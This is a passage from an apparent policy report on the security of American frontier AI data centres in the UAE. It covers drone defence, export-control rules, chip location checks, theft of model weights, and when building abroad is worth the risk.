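The fraction 1/n describes the computing power lost, but the effect on service can be smaller or larger. In the AWS case, losing one zone out of three did little harm to the storage service, but losing two crippled it. Software for a dispersed AI network would have to let each site work alone if it lost contact with the others. That is easier when the sites are running finished models than when they are jointly training a new one.

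Links between sites are another weakness, because an attacker can tap or cut a cable anywhere along its route. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that companies can secure such long-distance links against capable states, and the SL5 draft bans direct links between enclaves that hold model weights. RAND's earlier advice for SL5, as Harris and Harris summarise it, was to keep weights on a completely isolated network. An operator that followed either recommendation could still run a copy of the model at each site but would have to deliver updates on physical drives.

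Storing a model's weights at more sites creates more opportunities for theft. If each site has an independent 5% chance of having the weights stolen during its lifetime, the chance of at least one theft across five sites is about 23%. The operator could keep its most valuable model at just one site, but an attacker could then take that model offline by hitting that site. For most frontier models, a temporary outage would probably do less lasting harm than a theft, so spreading the weights across sites is worthwhile only if every site that holds them is well guarded.

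### Who supplies the air defence

A company can install cameras and radar to detect drones. But a government is very unlikely to let it fire missiles, or jam radio signals near an air base. UAE or American forces would have to do that.

The UAE has strong reasons to protect the sites. Daniel Benaim, a former American official responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, told Reuters that Gulf states had long marketed themselves as safe havens and now needed to reassure international investors. But the country also has cities, airports, oil terminals and desalination plants to defend. In a crisis, its commanders would decide whether to use interceptors to protect an American company's servers or these other targets. A host that wanted better terms from the operator could also move an air-defence battery away from the site and give a credible military reason for doing so.

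Even a good defence can fail against enough drones. If it has a 95% chance of stopping each drone, independently of the others, an attack by 20 drones has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through, and an attack by 100 is almost certain to. An interceptor missile can cost far more than a drone, but it is still worth firing if it saves a data centre full of expensive chips. The greater danger is running out of interceptors. Brookings warns that hardening and air defences may not reliably stop sustained swarms of cheap drones.

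The United States would probably have some part in defending the site even if Emirati soldiers operated the defences. The UAE uses American-made Patriot and THAAD interceptors and needs American help to replace them. American forces at Al Dhafra also fired Patriots in January 2022, when the Houthis launched missiles at Abu Dhabi. A data centre near the base might get similar help even if the United States had not formally promised to protect it.

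Both CSIS and Brookings argue that AI infrastructure could draw the United States further into defending the Gulf. Before the war, CSIS compared computing power with oil and predicted that it would keep the region important to Washington. The strikes on AWS are a poor test of this prediction because the United States was already fighting Iran. Amazon's public response was to repair what it could and move its customers elsewhere, which a company would do whether or not it expected military protection.

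The aftermath of the 2019 attack on Saudi oil plants is a better guide. The United States blamed Iran and sent troops and air-defence batteries to Saudi Arabia, but did not bomb Iran. An attack on an American-owned data centre might well bring a similar response. Pressure to retaliate would be greater if the attack killed American staff, or if American companies had no spare computing power at home.

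The host country also takes on a risk. Gulf states that hosted American bases became targets in the war, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). The Revolutionary Guard's explanation for the AWS strikes suggests that American data centres can attract attacks too. The UAE could therefore reasonably ask for American air defences in return for hosting the data centres, and Washington would find it harder to refuse as American AI companies came to rely on the sites.

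## Export rules and government agreements that set security conditions

The United States can decide whether American chips go to a data centre in Abu Dhabi, even though it can't send its own police there. A frontier site needs tens of thousands of accelerators to open and replacements every few years. The home state can therefore supply them on conditions that the operator might never secure by asking, such as inspections or a say over who handles the equipment. So far, the published American conditions mostly cover who receives and uses the chips, and include little about the security of the building.

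### How chip exports give Washington a lever

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the American export rules. If a product needs a licence, the exporter has to name the buyer and the intended use, and the bureau can refuse the licence or attach conditions to it. The rules also cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because their production relies on American technology. The rules still apply after delivery, so a buyer may need permission to send a chip to a third country or to pass it to another company in the same city.

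The US government has the most bargaining power before the first chips ship, when it can block the export until the operator accepts an inspector. After delivery, it can withhold only spare parts and newer chips.

Washington has used its export rules mainly to prevent diversion, in which a buyer could resell chips through front companies, redirect a shipment at the port, or report working chips as scrap. An inspector has a good chance of noticing missing chips. If 100 of the 35,000 chips delivered to a site are gone, and an inspector checks for 500 of them chosen at random by serial number, there is about a 76% chance that at least one will be missing. A missing chip is far easier to find than an altered server because it leaves an empty slot. A thief could fill that slot with a correctly labelled dummy, so the inspector should also run a short test on each chip.

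### The AI Diffusion Rule

Since October 2023, American exporters have needed licences to ship advanced chips to parts of the Middle East. In 2024 the Commerce Department began letting foreign data centres apply for advance approval, so their suppliers would not need a licence for each shipment. ThePrint quotes an American official's assurance that the government would work with the data centres and host governments on security.

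The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, would have turned this approach into a worldwide system. Its main conditions were:

- **Number of chips:** The UAE and most other countries would have faced strict limits on how many they could import, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*.
- **Onward transfer:** Buyers using one of the rule's exemptions had to certify that they would not pass the chips, or cloud access to them, outside a list of favoured countries, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains. For orders equivalent to more than about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the bureau had to receive the certificate before the first shipment.
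- **Site security:** Data-centre companies that wanted general approval had to meet standards for cyber-security, physical security and staff. The cyber-security standard drew on FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest baseline for commercial cloud services that hold unclassified data.
- **Model weights:** Exporters would have needed a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries.

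The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, days before companies had to comply. It formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026.

The rescission also removed the export category for AI model weights. If the rule had taken effect, OpenAI might have needed a licence to store its best weights in Abu Dhabi, and officials could have asked how it would protect them. The rule was the only American export rule discussed here that dealt directly with the security of a foreign site. It had many critics in industry and among American allies, mostly because of its limits on chips.

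### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department gave the UAE much easier access to American technology. The table summarises the terms for AI chips in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*.

| Recipient in the UAE | Needs a licence for AI chips? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | Excludes state-owned companies and government contractors |
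| G42 and Core42, its cloud company | No | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No | No expiry date |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor | Yes | The bureau intends to look favourably on applications |
| Other companies | Yes | May apply to join the approved list |

According to the rule's introduction, G42 and Core42 must become American companies by 6 April or apply again to keep their approval. The introduction doesn't define "American company". The legal text is stricter, because both approvals end automatically on that date unless the bureau gives notice otherwise, so a company that changed its nationality in time might still need the bureau to act. The approved list, the bureau's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026), had the same names and expiry date in late August.

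The recipient and every end user of the chips must be on the list. G42 can't lawfully pass a chip to an unlisted Emirati company without a licence, and separate controls still apply to sending one to China. When a company applies to join the list, the secretary of commerce consults the secretary of state and the national security adviser, and has 30 days to decide. The bureau considers how well the applicant can comply with the rules and whether it has done so in the past.

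The rule approves companies rather than buildings, and its list leaves the addresses of G42 and Core42 blank. It does not require physical protection, staff vetting, supervision of builders or safeguards for model weights. Khazna, which built the first two halls of Stargate UAE, is not on the list. It may not need to be if it only owns or maintains the building and never receives or uses the chips.

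G42, OpenAI and Oracle can now import chips for Stargate UAE without applying for licences. This leaves little room for the IAPS proposal to use chip licences to discourage Chinese components in foreign data centres. The government could still attach such conditions to a company's place on the list, but it would have to take the initiative, whereas with individual licences the question could come up at each application. The bureau expects the rule to reduce applications by about 50 a year across all the goods it covers.

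The July rule lets the eight American companies import certain security equipment, such as thermal cameras, without individual licences, which could directly help protect a site. But the rule may also help an attacker. In *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs notes that Emirati government bodies now appear eligible for an exemption covering "cybersecurity items", a category that includes some tools for breaking into computers. The bureau did not draw attention to this, and the firm advises exporters to check the text before relying on the exemption. Given Project Raven, an operator in Abu Dhabi also has reason to pay attention to the exemption.

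### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A Chinese company that can rent chips in another country doesn't need to smuggle them. The Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A data centre could therefore rent computing power to customers who could not lawfully have bought the chips, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

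The bureau narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. The document covers the same chips and models as earlier ones but uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI", because a presidential order changed the government's terminology.

The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such a customer later, its operator or owner needs a licence. Data centres that already served these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

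"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of a chip's speed. About 760 H100s reach that threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to one data centre or to a group that shares work and data over a network. A Chinese company might stay within the rule by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers. Training one model across all ten would be slow and awkward, but the company could run many copies of a finished model on them.

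The exemption for recommendation systems may also be hard to enforce. A customer could rent thousands of chips to run product recommendations and use some of them to train a different kind of model. The operator would have to monitor the work to notice, and confidential computing is designed to prevent that monitoring.

The November rule's remote-access control applies to data centres everywhere, including Abu Dhabi. It is a control on a particular use, and the approvals in the July rule don't override such controls. G42 or OpenAI would therefore need a licence to rent a large part of a cluster to a Chinese company, even though neither needs one to receive the chips.

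The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees an unusually high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. The UAE is not among the five, although the July rule describes it as a trading hub whose transport links smugglers might exploit. If a country tolerates evasion, the bureau may restrict imports from it or downgrade its export status. Abu Dhabi could lose a lot from such penalties, so it has a strong reason to keep Chinese customers from secretly renting capacity.

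In a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau says it aims to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. The rule requires the operator to investigate its customers, but it doesn't protect the operator's own models from someone working for the host.

### What is public about the UAE agreements

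The UAE and the United States have also made agreements that may contain security conditions, but few of the terms are public. The two governments agreed on a framework for AI cooperation in May 2025. Reports at the time described imports of up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*. The July 2026 rule refers to the framework but sets no annual limit.

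In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 advanced chips each to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi AI company. The approval depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) supports building more AI infrastructure in the Gulf but urges the department to publish these requirements. Publishing them would help other companies plan and would let outsiders judge how rigorous they are, including whether they go beyond basic physical security to cover supervision of construction.

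G42 responded to the American conditions with its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of technical and compliance controls for the chips it receives. The company describes it as "approved under" Commerce Department guidelines in a statement carried by AI Spectrum India's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. While G42 was still waiting for licences, someone familiar with its position told Semafor that the company relied on "gold-standard" measures to keep chips from reaching China. The same article, *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, quotes G42's claim that its framework offers "verifiable assurance" against diversion.

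The US government has partly endorsed this claim. After a meeting in March 2026, the State Department described the environment as "already operational" and acknowledged G42's progress, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). It added that G42 and its American partners were exploring a "common operating picture", a military term for a display that lets several organisations see the same information. If American officials could use such a display to track the location and use of every chip, G42 would find it much harder to hide a missing rack. But someone has to supply the display's data, and an American official would still need to visit the site to check that the data matched the machines.

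These public statements don't specify who inspects the Regulated Technology Environment, how often, or whether inspectors can arrive unannounced. They also don't specify who sees the results or what the penalty is for a breach. The Commerce Department has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the Emirati authorities to monitor sensitive American goods. The officer could check the chips, but inspecting a cluster for altered hardware would take a team of specialists.

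Microsoft's agreement with G42 is older. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies backed the deal with a binding agreement that gave assurances to the US and UAE governments. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* lists the Biden administration's support for the partnership among the administration's important steps in the Gulf.

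Microsoft's seat on G42's board gives it information about the business, but directors don't usually inspect server rooms. Public accounts of the agreement don't name an independent inspector. Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could seek financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London. This avoids the Emirati courts, but it leaves enforcement to Microsoft, which has invested $1.5 billion in G42 and might prefer to settle a minor breach quietly.

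### What a location check can show

In May 2025, US lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks for advanced AI chips. It would also require chipmakers to report any diversion they learned about, according to Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025). Introducing the bill did not make these requirements binding, and the July 2026 rule doesn't require location checks either.

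A location check measures how long a chip takes to respond. A landmark, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. If the round trip takes time t and the signal travels at speed v, the chip can be no farther than vt/2 from the landmark, because the signal has to go there and back.

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The chip could be much closer, because winding cables, network switches and signing the number all add delay. A smuggler can slow the reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away. A radio link could carry the signal at about 300,000 kilometres per second, so a cautious checker would set the limit at 1,500 kilometres.

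From a landmark in Abu Dhabi, this is good enough to rule out China, which is about 2,400 kilometres away at its nearest point, but not Iran, whose mainland is only about 230 kilometres away. Ruling out Iran would require a reply within 2.3 milliseconds, or about 1.5 if the smuggler might use radio, and network delays would sometimes make chips that haven't been moved miss that deadline. Using several landmarks helps, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

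The check also depends on the chip's key staying secret. If a thief extracted the key, another machine near the landmark could sign the replies while the real chip ran in another country. The attacks on confidential computing described earlier extracted keys from server processors, though not from Nvidia's accelerators.

Even a perfect location check could not show whether someone had opened the machine. A technician who fits an interposer to a server's memory doesn't move the accelerator, so its replies take as long as before. If he has to switch the server off for an hour, the landmark records some missed replies, as it would during an ordinary repair. The check also can't show who is using the chip or what model it is running. Customs officers can use it to confirm where a chip is, but the owner of the weights needs another way to monitor the rack.

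### Four threats and what the instruments do about them

The table tests each arrangement against diversion, remote misuse by a prohibited customer, theft of weights and sabotage.

| Instrument | Diversion | Remote misuse | Theft of weights | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced | Limits on chips, and certificates from buyers | Limits on cloud access | Licences for weights, and security standards for approved companies | Partly covered by physical security standards |
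| July 2026 rule | Approved recipients and users only | Little beyond existing controls | No conditions | No conditions, but easier imports of some security equipment |
| November 2026 rule | Licences for five countries, not including the UAE | Licences for large-scale use by companies from embargoed countries | No protection for the operator's own weights | None |
| Regulated Technology Environment | Its main stated purpose | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
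| Microsoft's agreement with G42 | General assurances | General assurances | Unclear | Unclear |
| Location checks | Strong over long distances if the key stays secret | None | None | Can reveal an outage but not its cause |

Current rules and agreements are strongest against diversion, which is also the easiest of the four threats to check. Copying the weights leaves the originals in place, so a government has little it can count to verify compliance. It could instead require measures that inspectors can check, such as having trained observers present during construction or two people in the server hall at all times.

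Rules against diversion may still help a little against theft. Someone who steals weights needs chips to run them, and a country with fewer smuggled chips can run fewer copies. This benefit is small in the UAE, where the government itself can now import advanced AI chips without a licence.

### The dispute over the July rule

The Commerce Department justifies the July rule largely by the UAE's value as a partner. It cites decades of cooperation against Iran and its allies, the country's "key role" during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February, and Emirati investments in the United States worth more than $1 trillion. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, adds that the change creates new sales for American technology companies.

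The department credits the UAE with a system for controlling sensitive trade and a commitment to protecting technology. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, describes the infrastructure the company shares with the United States as a new benchmark for secure computing, and has promised to match what it builds in the UAE with construction in America. The new status is also a diplomatic success for Abu Dhabi. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) reports that the UAE lobbied for years to get it and that neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia has it.

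*The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) notes that the administration has significantly relaxed its controls on AI exports to the UAE, and argues that it is unclear what the United States received in return. Other critics worry about China, citing G42's past business with the Chinese technology company Huawei. According to The Edge Singapore, G42 has more recently tried to distance itself from Huawei. A minority staff report for the Senate Banking Committee accuses the administration of benefiting the UAE despite significant security concerns.

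The Commerce Department's argument is stronger on chip diversion than on site security. The UAE fought alongside the United States against Iran, so it is unlikely to send chips there, and it would risk its new status by sending them to China. But even a loyal ally might want a copy of an American model, and allies do spy on each other. The department doesn't address this possibility in its published case.

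Leber and colleagues are right to question what Washington gained, because it has given up an easy way to ask for more. It can still remove a company from the list or deny the whole country the next generation of chips. The unpublished framework of May 2025 may also contain strict conditions, but secret conditions are hard to rely on. A company deciding whether to put its weights in Abu Dhabi needs to know who will inspect the site and whether anyone will tell it the results.

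The April 2027 deadline gives the department another chance to negotiate. It could make renewal of G42's approval conditional on American inspectors having regular access to the halls and Khazna opening its construction records to them. The deadline doesn't apply to OpenAI or Oracle, so the department would have to address their duties as operators separately. If G42 became an American company, it would be easier to sue or fine in the United States, but its guards, technicians and buildings would still be in Abu Dhabi, where the Emirati government could get to them before American authorities could.

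## Deciding which AI work can be run abroad

American export rules now let OpenAI and Oracle bring chips to Abu Dhabi, but leave the companies to decide what to run on them. Keeping the most valuable work at home may be a developer's best protection, because a host state can't copy weights that are never sent there. But it also gives up some of the benefits that drew the developer abroad.

### Why companies build abroad

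The main attraction of building abroad is electricity. The International Energy Agency expects data centres worldwide to use about 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, which is more than double what they use now and equal to an average of about 108 gigawatts. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* cites the agency's estimate that grid constraints could delay around 20% of planned projects. Large transformers are another bottleneck. Imports met 71% of American demand for them in 2023, so the August 2026 order on foreign power equipment could lengthen the wait for new ones.

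Some earlier forecasts made the American power shortage look worse than it was. In 2024 Transformer cited a prediction that AI data centres would need another 130 gigawatts by 2030, while American power generation would grow by only 30 gigawatts. The first figure was for the whole world, so the gap between the two doesn't measure the American shortage.

According to Brookings, the United States still has one of the world's shortest waits for a new site to get electricity, known as "time-to-power". Developers can shorten it by building a power plant next to the data centre, although they then compete for scarce gas turbines. They can also train one model across several smaller sites. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), describes how Microsoft links distant data centres with dedicated fibre for this purpose. A company that followed the SL5 draft might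 be unable to do this with its best models, because the draft limits how fast weights can leave a building.

Local opposition is growing too. AGSI cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, opposition rose from 49% to 61% in four months, with 54% of Republicans and nearly 70% of Democrats opposed. Brookings reports that some counties already have moratoriums on new data centres, and that bipartisan bills for statewide ones are advancing.

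The Gulf states offer land, energy, quick permits and money. *Saudi Arabia bets on exporting computing, AI to the world* (Arab News, 2026) quotes the head of the Saudi developer DataVolt, who says the country could become one of the largest exporters of computing power within eight to ten years. He has an interest in that forecast, since his company is trying to speed up construction of a $1 billion data centre at NEOM, a new development on the Red Sea (Martin, 2026, *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM*).

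Most of this capacity has not been built. MEED's *Gulf data centre ambitions face delivery test* (2026) describes the region's planned projects as almost entirely at the design stage. In November President Trump also threatened to tax companies that build abroad, which MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) describes as a new risk to projects worth $153 billion. Building in the Gulf may therefore not save developers time.

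Training gains nothing from being near users. Serving users from a nearby site reduces delay, but often by too little to matter. Abu Dhabi is about 11,400 kilometres from northern Virginia's data centres, so a signal in optical fibre takes at least 0.11 seconds to make the round trip. Someone waiting several seconds for a written answer would hardly notice. The delay matters more for live speech or controlling a robot. Serving users locally also saves bandwidth.

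Some supporters also argue that if the United States refuses to supply its partners, they may turn to China. Transformer warned in 2024 that blocking chip exports could push Arab countries closer to Beijing. The risk is real, but it is mainly a reason to give partners access to good models and chips. The UAE could have both without hosting the training of OpenAI's next model. A host could also use the chips to help China, by renting them to Chinese companies or by training models and sending them there.

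### Why serving a model puts its weights at the site

Serving a model is sensitive work, as training is, because the site that runs the model must hold its weights. A language model writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time, and each one requires a calculation that runs through the model's layers. The accelerators doing that calculation need the weights in their memory. If a site in Abu Dhabi sent every question to Virginia instead, the weights could stay in Virginia, but the accelerators in Abu Dhabi would go unused.

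A developer could in theory split the model and keep a few layers at home. Generating each word fragment would then require a round trip across the ocean, which in the simplest design would limit output to fewer than nine fragments a second. A thief who copied the part held abroad would still have most of the weights, and might be able to train replacements for the missing layers.

A large site also holds many copies of a model. The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi could power roughly 1,100 racks, based on the earlier estimate of 20,000 servers at 18 to a rack. If each rack held one copy, a thief would need to steal only one of about 1,100. Thiergart and colleagues therefore put serving in the same isolated enclaves as training and fine-tuning.

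### Sorting the work by what it exposes

Thiergart and colleagues let each company decide which of its models are capable enough to need SL5. The levels in the table below are therefore judgements based on what a thief or saboteur could gain.

| Work | What is on site | Cost of theft | Cost of a stoppage | Suitable level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Unfinished weights, training code, data and results | A rival gets the model, perhaps before its release, and learns how to make the next one | The next model is late | SL5 |
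| Research on unreleased models | Weights, code, experiments and ideas | A rival gets methods that may stay useful for years | Research slows until it can move | SL5, with equal protection for ideas |
| Serving a released model | Finished weights, serving software and users' data | A rival can run the model without restrictions until it is out of date | Users wait, or move to another site | SL4, or SL5 for the most dangerous models |
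| Serving an openly downloadable model | Public weights and users' data | Users lose privacy, but the weights were already public | Users move to another site | SL3 |
| Ordinary cloud services | Customers' programs and data | Depends on the customer | Can be severe for a bank or hospital | SL2 or SL3, higher for government secrets |

A thief at a site where a model is trained could steal more than the finished model. Engineers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model that let them resume training after a fault. A late checkpoint may be almost as useful to a thief as the final version. The training code could be worth more than either, because a rival could also use it to build later models.

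Research on unreleased models is hard to separate from serving models to users, because much of it consists of running a model. If thousands of AI agents are designing experiments at a site, the machines are doing inference, but the site contains some of the developer's most valuable ideas. Brookings counts this "inference for research" among the work that is particularly risky to run abroad. A promise to use a foreign site only for inference is therefore too weak unless it also excludes internal research.

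RAND has a separate set of five levels for protecting research insights. A site might be secure enough for a finished model but not for a research team, because a model's size slows down a thief, while an important research idea can be short enough to send in an email.

The theft of a released model does less harm as time passes, because a stolen copy is worth very little once an equally good model is free to download. A developer could therefore serve its newest model only from data centres at home, and send it to Abu Dhabi when a better one replaces it. Emirati users could still reach the newest model over the network, with a delay of little more than a tenth of a second. Government customers that insisted on keeping their data in the country would have to wait to use each model until it was sent there.

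Running an open model abroad removes the risk of stolen weights, but the host could still read users' questions, divert the chips or alter the model to give misleading answers. A customer can compare a downloaded file with the published version, but can't easily tell whether the server is running that file.

No one has announced a guard force or supervision of the builders for the first buildings of Stargate UAE, so they seem suitable only for open models and many ordinary cloud services. OpenAI may have undisclosed safeguards that would justify running more sensitive work there. But the project appeals to the UAE because it offers access to the most advanced models, which would be the most dangerous to keep there.

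### Which standards could a foreign site meet?

A company trying to prove that a foreign site was safe for a particular kind of work would have few documents to use. No security standard specifically for AI data centres existed when IAPS called for one. The main attempts since then are of very different kinds.

Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, came out in July 2026, and NIST took comments until 25 September. The draft compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers and divides the computing environment into four zones, for calculation, storage, user access and management. It covers threats such as malicious firmware, poisoned training data and tenants who break into each other's work. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and staff to related work.

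Those omissions include most of what makes a foreign site different. The draft also recommends confidential computing to protect against the data centre's own operators, even though that technology is weak against physical attacks. The draft is voluntary and has no section on foreign sites, but the law firm Wiley notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that earlier NIST publications became requirements in government contracts. If this one did too, it could apply to a site in Abu Dhabi whose operator wanted to sell computing power to the US government.

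RAND's SL3 standard, which was on the agenda of NIST's July workshop, is harder to assess because RAND does not appear to have published the text. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* is a separate, general guide that recommends guards, badges and keeping camera footage for 90 days. If the SL3 standard follows RAND's original definition, it is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders, so a site could meet it in full and still be easy for the host country's intelligence service to enter.

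The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) is a gap analysis of widely used security rules, including the international standard ISO 27001. It finds that none was designed for AI training. The usual approach is to inspect traffic at the network's edge, but most traffic in a training cluster runs between accelerators, too fast for ordinary tools to monitor. The rules also give too little guidance on protecting checkpoints, and rarely recommend enough protection against emanations.

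The think tank also points out that stopping a cluster to investigate an alarm is expensive. If the $30 billion Stargate UAE cluster lost its value evenly over five years, each idle hour would cost nearly $700,000. An operator might hesitate to lose that much over a suspicious log entry. The think tank recommends adapting the strictest version of NIST's general controls, much as Thiergart and colleagues have done for SL5. Its analysis covers training sites with one owner and one tenant, so a site with a foreign landlord and several customers would raise further questions.

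RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) offers a design for running finished models at SL5. It uses "data diodes", hardware that lets data travel in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. Such a site could be built now with proven technology, but its fixed software and limited connections would make it unsuitable for most commercial services. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and governments will mostly want to keep that work at home.

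| Document | Main coverage | Treatment of foreign sites | Who would certify a site |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's draft SP 800-239 | The computing environment | No section | Nobody, as it is voluntary guidance |
| RAND's SL3 standard | Presumably criminals and insiders | Not public | Not public |
| The Foundation for American Innovation's analysis | Gaps in existing rules for training sites | Defines its case by ownership and use, not country | Nobody, as it is not a standard |
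| SL5 draft | Theft and sabotage by the strongest states | No section, though screening staff abroad is an open question | The company's own security officer |

A government official decides whether a SCIF is secure enough, but the SL5 draft leaves the equivalent decision about a data centre to the company's chief security officer or the site's security manager. At a foreign site, this person might have to tell colleagues that a $30 billion cluster can't open because nobody watched the concrete being poured. Some would do it, but the company would be under great pressure to find someone who would approve the site anyway.

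The host country's regulator can't credibly certify that a building is secure against its own government. American officials would have less of a conflict of interest, but would need the host's permission to inspect. Independent auditors already certify companies under ISO 27001 in many countries, but few could find a transmitter hidden in a wall. The best option is probably a joint team of independent auditors and American government specialists, with a right to arrive unannounced. The team should certify each site for a particular kind of work, so that approval to serve an old model doesn't also permit training a new one.

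### When earlier capacity is worth the risk

A foreign site is worth building when the value of getting computing power earlier exceeds the added expected loss from theft and long outages. If V is the value of the earlier capacity, p is the added chance of theft and L is the loss a theft would cause, then V must be greater than p × L plus the chance of a long outage multiplied by the loss it would cause.

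The figures below are assumptions, not estimates for any real site. In this example, the foreign site opens a year before a domestic one, and that extra year is worth $2 billion after expenses for either kind of work.

| Assumption | Serving a released model | Training a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Value of opening a year earlier | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Added chance of theft | 5% | 5% |
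| Cost of theft | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Added chance of a long outage | 10% | 10% |
| Cost of a long outage | $3 billion | $6 billion |
| **Expected extra loss** | **$0.8 billion** | **$5.6 billion** |
| **Better choice** | **Build abroad** | **Wait and build at home** |

The answer is the opposite for training because a theft from the training site would cause ten times the loss, including the harm to the United States if a rival state got both the model and the methods behind it. With the other assumptions unchanged, serving abroad would remain worthwhile until the added chance of theft reached 17%, and training abroad until it reached 1.4%. Nobody can measure the risk at a new site accurately enough to be confident that it is below 1.4%, whereas 17% leaves much more room for error.

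A longer delay at home can reverse the result. If the domestic site would open three years later instead of one, and the value tripled to $6 billion, training abroad would be only just worthwhile. The dispute over American power supplies therefore matters a great deal, and America's ability to supply power to new sites quickly counts against training abroad.

The developer may also reach a different answer from its government. Suppose it would bear only a fifth of the cost of a theft, with the rest falling on national security and other American companies. Its own expected loss from training abroad would be $1.6 billion, so it would build, even though the total expected loss would be $5.6 billion. This difference is a good reason for the government to have a say in what runs at a foreign site.

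Serving models abroad can also free chips at home for training, so the choice between training and serving abroad is less stark than it appears in the table. A developer that moves some of its serving from Texas to Abu Dhabi, for example, gets much of the benefit of the extra capacity without sending its training code abroad. This works only if the chips at home have networks fast enough for training and the developer has enough serving work that it is willing to move.

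### How safe are sites at home?

The comparison depends on how much risk building abroad adds to the risk at home, which is already far from zero. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) judged that no company then met SL3. The head of the SL5 Task Force said in *Security* that developers sometimes kept weights on researchers' laptops, though she expected this to become less common. Ahmad Abouammo and Linwei Ding both worked for companies in California. Servers in Texas and Abu Dhabi also share many of the same components.

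No U.S. federal agency is in charge of analysing new threats to data centres and leading the response to an attack, according to American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026). *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the government must treat the security of frontier labs as its own responsibility rather than a private business decision.

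Poor security at home reduces the risk that a foreign site adds, because a thief may already have the model. Suppose the developer keeps a copy at home either way, and the weights have a 40% chance of being stolen there and a 5% chance of being stolen from the foreign site. Using the foreign site then raises the total chance of theft only from 40% to 43%. But under the assumptions above, the domestic risk would have to exceed 72% before training abroad became worthwhile. Even that threshold assumes that a second theft does no harm, although the second thief might be a different country.

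Location still matters. Many American sites may fail to use their advantages, such as help from the FBI and guards who don't answer to a foreign government, but they can start using them. An operator in Abu Dhabi would need permission for several of these from the host government, which may itself be the threat.

### Three positions on building abroad

Some people would keep all frontier work at home. Konstantin Pilz and Yusuf Mahmood warned in 2024 that weights would be harder to protect abroad, which supports this view, as does the damage to Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. Pilz also worried that a host country would have more influence over policy on copyright, safety and who may use the computers. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) criticises Washington for making investment in such sites a "loyalty test" and then also using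 them for military purposes.

Keeping frontier work at home is the safest policy if American power and planning can keep up. It is also simple to check, because the only question is whether a company has weights abroad. If the policy covered released models, though, the United States would have to serve the world from its own grid, and most Americans don't want a data centre nearby. Partners would also have more reason to buy Chinese systems. A tax on building abroad would be a poor way to carry out the policy, because it would discourage sites for open models as much as sites for training.

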